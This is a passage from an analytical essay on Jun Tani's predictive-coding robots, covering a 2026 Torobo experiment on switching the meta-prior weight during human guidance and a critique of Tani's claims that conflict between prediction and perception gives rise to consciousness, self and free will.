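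Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, moved the rule onto Torobo while a person held its arms. The network predicted four joint angles, with w fixed at 0.01 in training. During contact, w switched between 1.0 and a low value, which was 0.01 in the first two tasks and 0.001 in the third. The rule uses Ē, the average error that remains in the 100-step window after error regression has done its work:

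- chance of switching from high to low w = sigmoid((Ē − 0.040) / Temp)
- chance of switching from low to high w = sigmoid((Thr_L − Ē) / Temp)

Temp sets how sharply the chance of switching changes with Ē. With the Temp of 0.005 used in the first two tasks, a network at high w has a 12% chance of switching at the next step when Ē is 0.03, 50% at 0.04 and 88% at 0.05. The separate lower threshold, Thr_L, which is 0.0005 in those tasks, makes the network less likely to switch straight back.

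In task 1, the robot moved by itself for 100 steps, and then the person guided it through one learned movement for 200 steps. In task 2, the person changed the movement halfway through, in an order that broke the pattern of the training data. Task 3 had no schedule, and the person guided the arms continuously. The table gives the average error in predicting the joint angles one step ahead. It also gives the excess torque, a signal in the robot's controller that rises when the robot's commands conflict with the motion the person imposes.

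| Task | Prediction error, high w | Prediction error, low w | Excess torque, high w (N·m) | Excess torque, low w (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3276 | 0.1152 | 6.86 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 0.2544 | 0.1192 | 6.84 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.4322 | 0.3447 | 13.14 | 10.89 |

With low w, the robot predicted the person's next movement better and resisted it less in all three tasks. The gain was smallest in task 3, where the network could fit the person's recent movement well but still fail to predict the next one.

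The averages come from only four trained networks, and one author guided the robot. A rule now sets the balance that Tani once set by hand, but Oyama and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds by hand after looking at preliminary runs. They used different settings for task 3.

A more serious problem is that the error determined which periods were compared. The rule switches to low w after errors have built up and back to high w after they have fallen, so the person tends to start a new movement while w is high. The initial mismatch is then counted under high w, while low w covers the later part of the movement, when the window already contains some of it. For the first two tasks, the analysis leaves out the five steps after each switch, but that is a small correction with a 100-step window. Part of the difference is probably real, because weakening the pull of the prior should help the network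 follow the person, but these figures cannot show how much.

Oyama and colleagues did not include a run with w held constant, and they say such comparisons are still needed to find out whether switching has any advantage. In the first two tasks, the low value was the one used in training, and a robot that kept it throughout might have done as well or better. They argue that high w is sometimes useful because a robot should rely on its learned predictions when its sensors are unreliable, but none of the three tasks tested this. They also acknowledge that the present rule would respond to a faulty sensor in the wrong direction, because the persistent errors would lower w and make the robot follow that sensor more closely.

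## Does conflict between prediction and perception produce conscious awareness?

Tani connected prediction error with consciousness before he developed error regression. In *An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, Tani (1998) describes a wheeled robot whose learning alternated between calm and disordered periods, and argues that its "self" becomes aware during the disordered ones. He has since made the same argument about other robots, sometimes as a metaphor and sometimes more literally.

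### The robot that kept losing its way

The robot travelled clockwise round a closed workspace, following the outer wall. On each circuit it passed three corners and two coloured objects, and a recurrent network learned to predict which of these landmarks would come next and where. The robot had one camera, which it pointed left to follow the wall and right to recognise objects, and it could not steer while the camera pointed right.

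At each landmark the program measured how well the prediction matched what the robot perceived. If the match was good, predictions strongly influenced what the robot recognised, and it looked at objects only briefly. If the match was poor, the robot relied more on the camera and looked for longer. After every 15 landmarks the robot "slept", and its network trained on the latest sequence and older ones that it replayed from memory. This training used errors to change the network's weights, which error regression does not do.

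Tani ran three trials of 105 landmarks, or about 21 circuits, each. He recorded the prediction errors, filmed the robot's path from above, and let the trained network run on its own predictions to see what pattern it had learned. In the steady phases, the network cycled through five states, one per landmark, and the robot drove smoothly. In the unsteady phases, the network never settled into a repeating cycle, and some of its activity was chaotic. The robot meandered and missed corners and objects.

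The workspace stayed the same throughout these trials, so the disorder came from the robot's own activity. Poor predictions made it look at objects for longer, and its path drifted because it could not steer. It then missed landmarks and trained on a faulty sequence, which made its later predictions worse. But in the third trial, learning brought the errors right down. When Tani then added a corner to the workspace, they rose again and stayed high for about 60 landmarks.

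Tani locates self-consciousness in the unsteady phases because the robot's expectations conflict with the world only in those phases. He argues that while the two agree, nothing distinguishes the "subjective mind" from the "objective world", and no conflict attracts the robot's attention. He compares the robot to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's carpenter, who notices the hammer, and himself as its user, only when the hammering goes wrong. Self-consciousness would then come and go. Tani defines the self as the underlying structure that produces both the steady and unsteady phases. He also says that "subjective mind" is only a metaphor when applied to a robot, and that such descriptions of consciousness may never be more than metaphorical.

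### From metaphor to "formal consciousness"

In the 2007 article, Tani applies the idea to error regression. When the imitating humanoid or the robot arm has to change its movement, its predictions fail and regression makes large adjustments. At these moments of "breakdown", he writes, the system becomes "conscious" (his quotation marks) of the gap between its expectation and reality. While the two agree, it has nothing to be "conscious" about.

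The 2009 paper describes three kinds of self. Tani finds a "minimal self", the bare sense of being the one who has an experience, in the navigation robot. He finds a "social self" in the imitation game, where most of the five players said they occasionally felt that the robot had a will of its own. They tended to feel this midway through the session, when they could predict only some of its movements. The robot arm is his example of a "self-referential self". Its higher network could recombine segments of its experience, much as a person can recall the past as a series of events.

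Tani suggests that all three depend on criticality, a state in which a small disturbance can have an effect of almost any size. The standard example is a steep sand pile, where one more grain may move a few others or start an avalanche. Successful prediction could have brought the navigation robot to such a state. As its errors fell, it spent less time looking at each object and expected a more exact image, so eventually a little noise could make it fail. The intervals between its large errors roughly followed a power law, which is typical of criticality. But the data came from only three runs, and Tani acknowledges he might need more to confirm the pattern. The evidence for the social self is also weak, because the players' impressions show how people saw the robot, not whether it had any experience.

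Tani's 2016 book, *Exploring Robotic Minds*, extends the argument to free will. White and Tani (2017), in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches*, summarise its main experiment. A robot that had learned several movement sequences combined them in new ways without instruction, and Tani occasionally took hold of its hands to change what it was doing. The resistance between his hands and the robot's became an error signal, which altered the network's internal state and made new movements more likely. Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, reports the book's interpretation that intentions arise through chaos in the slow, higher levels of the network, and that the system becomes aware of them only when they conflict with what it perceives. If people work the same way, someone reaching for a cup might become aware of the intention only when something blocks their hand.

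The experiment shows that a network can produce movements its teacher neither chose nor expected. White and Tani also claim that it isolates the dynamics from which free will emerges. But unpredictability is not enough for free will, since the weather is also chaotic and has no will. To be free, the robot's choices would have to be its own in some stronger sense, which the experiment does not establish.

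White, a philosopher, and Tani also distinguish "simulated" from "formal" consciousness. A system with simulated consciousness only behaves convincingly, for example by passing as human in conversation. For formal consciousness they set three conditions:

- The system repeatedly reconciles its intentions with what it perceives, moving between stable and unstable states as it does so.
- It develops a "private language", an internal code based on its own experience, and learns to translate this into common terms.
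- It shares a world of objects with others, which gives the common terms their meaning.

They count Tani's robots as examples. They reject both convincing behaviour and copied patterns of brain activity as proof of consciousness, because a "zombie", a system with no experience, might have either. The same objection applies to their own conditions, since a zombie might also pass through unstable states and develop an internal code. They answer that the robots show how such patterns arise instead of just reproducing them. That may explain the patterns better, but it leaves open whether any experience accompanies them.

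Tani's group has since used more cautious language. In their 2026 paper on the robot that switches its own meta-prior, Oyama, Sawada and Tani call the parallel with mind-wandering functional, not phenomenological, meaning that they are comparing what the two processes do and not what they feel like.

### Three claims in one

Tani's statements about conflict combine three claims that need different evidence:

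- **Revision:** conflict between prediction and perception makes the system revise its internal state.
- **Awareness:** conflict makes the system aware of its own expectation as something separate from the world.
- **Experience:** conflict gives rise to felt experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system.

The robots demonstrate revision, both in the imitation experiments and in the arm's change of task.

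Whether the experiments demonstrate awareness depends on how we define the word. Tani described the navigation robot's measure of its own accuracy as a type of "awareness", again in quotation marks, because the robot used it to decide how far to trust its predictions. This is a form of self-monitoring, but the measure is a single number, with no information about what the robot expected or how the world differed. The two-level arm comes closer to awareness, since its higher network predicted PB values that the sensory errors could then contradict. But the experiments did not test whether the robot could use the fact that it had been wrong for any other purpose, such as telling someone.

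No measurement in any of these experiments bears directly on experience. Tani reaches that claim by inference, which in outline runs as follows:

1. While prediction and perception agree, nothing separates the system's expectation from the world.
2. When they conflict, the two come apart, and the system has to work to reconcile them.
3. Working to reconcile one's own expectation with the world involves being conscious of the gap.
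4. Therefore consciousness arises when prediction and perception conflict.

Premise 1 is true of the robots' behaviour but not of their computation. The program compares prediction with sensation at every step, even when the difference is close to zero. The comparison requires both values, so the program keeps them separate in the steady phases too, and only the size of the difference changes.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as work. Tani (2019) argues in *Accounting for the Minimal Self and the Narrative Self* that breakdown "should entail consciousness" because inferring the new intention takes considerable effort. His example is a network that was shown people switching between movements and recovered from each switch within about ten steps. The navigation robot did spend more time looking when its predictions were poor, but in error regression the experimenter usually fixes the number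 of passes in advance. During a breakdown the latent values change more, but the amount of computation doesn't increase unless the program normally stops early when errors are small.

Premise 3 is the main link between the robots and consciousness, and it rests on analogy with human life, especially with Heidegger's carpenter. But the carpenter is already awake and experiencing things before the hammer fails. When it fails, he starts to notice the hammer and himself. The example therefore supports the claim about awareness but does little to explain where experience comes from.

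### Is correcting an error enough?

Many simple devices use sensor readings to correct their predictions. A phone's location software, for example, predicts where the phone should be, compares the prediction with the satellite signal and adjusts it. If correcting predictions were enough for consciousness, this software would be conscious.

White and Tani agree that minimising error is not enough for consciousness. They argue that a process that does nothing else settles into equilibrium and stays there, and that consciousness also requires "circular causality", in which the system acts on the world, the world's response alters the system's intentions, and the altered intentions lead to new actions. This keeps the system from settling permanently. A small change in where the navigation robot looked could affect its steering, then what it recognised, and eventually what it remembered.

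The phone fails this test because its estimates do not make it move. Human balance is a harder case. A standing person's body sways, senses the sway and corrects it, and each correction changes what the body senses next. This loop runs continuously through the body and the world, yet people are hardly ever aware of it.

Requiring criticality as well would exclude some of these cases, but also some of Tani's own. When a person switched movements in front of the humanoid robot that was imitating them, the conflict came from outside the robot, and it soon settled into the new movement. Nothing suggests that the system was in a critical state. Tani still wrote in 2009 that "self-consciousness" might arise at that moment, and his 2019 example has the same form.

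One could defend Tani's idea by saying that only errors that force a change of intention become conscious. Swaying doesn't change a person's intention to stand, but a stumble interrupts the intention to walk, and people do notice stumbling. This seems to me the most promising version of the idea, but it changes the theory by making the explanation depend on a special level of the system that holds intentions. Its defenders would then have to explain why people feel revisions to that level but not to others.

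### Can there be awareness without conflict?

People experience many things that they fully expect. Someone listening to a favourite song knows each note before it comes and still hears it. If consciousness arose only when prediction and perception conflicted, people would not consciously hear a song they knew perfectly.

White and Tani come close to accepting that consciousness requires error. They write that a state entirely free of error would, paradoxically, be consciousness of nothing at all. They point to routine actions such as making coffee, which a person may finish without being able to say how. But being unable to describe an action afterwards does not show that the person had no experience at the time, because they may just not remember it.

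Tani and White (2020), in *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, give a better answer. They say the minimal self is already present but implicit when action goes smoothly, and becomes an object of consciousness when action breaks down. They draw on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's view that a movement feels like one's own because its sensory consequences are already familiar when they occur. On this account, successful prediction produces the basic sense of self, and failure draws attention to it. This fits the example of the favourite song, which the listener can hear without thinking about being a listener. It also makes the claim much narrower, because conflict cannot produce a sense of self that is already present.

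Another possible reply, again a reconstruction, is that no prediction is perfect. Even a familiar song differs slightly from what the listener expects, so there is always a little conflict and therefore a little consciousness. But the robots' steady phases also contained small errors, so by this reasoning the robots would be conscious all the time, and Tani's contrast between conscious and unconscious phases would become a difference of degree.

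Other theorists who see the brain as a prediction system, among them Hohwy, Anil Seth and Andy Clark, generally connect what a person experiences with the prediction that best explains the sensory signals. The remaining error helps to decide which prediction wins, but the person does not experience the error itself. In binocular rivalry, for example, one eye is shown a face and the other a house, and people mostly see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. On Hohwy's account, they see the currently winning prediction. While they see the face, the signals from the other eye conflict with that prediction, and this unexplained error eventually helps to overturn it.

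This is a problem for the claim that conflict produces experience, because the conflict is there throughout and the person doesn't notice it. It is much less of a problem for the claim that revision produces experience, because Tani's robots also keep one interpretation until the errors against it are strong enough to make them switch to another. The two views would be compatible if the winning prediction determined what a person experiences and the error determined when that experience changes.

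Tani comes closest to evidence from human experience when he discusses schizophrenia, in which some patients feel that someone else is controlling their movements. In an earlier simulation, Yamashita and Tani slightly disturbed the connections from the higher level of a robot's network to its sensorimotor level. The network then produced prediction errors that nothing in the world had caused, and these errors changed its intentions. Tani suggests that similar false errors could make patients feel that their actions are not their own. If he is right, prediction error can change what an experience is like, in particular whose action a movement seems to be. But the patients would be conscious even without the false errors, so the case does not show that error creates experience.

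### How others have received the claim

Outside researchers have mostly treated Tani's proposal as a source of ideas. Chella includes it in a review of whether artificial consciousness could help make AI systems ethical. He adds that a robot of this kind could generate good or bad behaviour and might learn values that restrain the bad. He describes the mechanism but does not test whether it produces consciousness.

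Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) call the 1998 study pioneering in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, but their robot learns to tell itself from the world without any breakdown. The simulated humanoid lies on its back, waving its arms under a rotating cot mobile. Its network learns which parts of the camera image belong to its body because those parts move together with its joints. When the researchers removed the joint signals, the network could no longer reliably separate its body from its surroundings. Agreement between the senses was therefore enough for a basic distinction between self and world, whereas in Tani's 1998 account that distinction becomes explicit only through conflict.

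Manneschi and colleagues describe the distinction their robot learns as "anoetic", meaning that it involves no reflection on the self, and they do not claim that the robot is self-aware. They think Tani's idea could be useful for the next stage, in which a higher system would monitor whether the lower ones were achieving their goals and the robot might begin to represent itself as a subject. Conflict would then have a role similar to the one in Tani and White's 2020 account, where it draws attention to a self that is already there.
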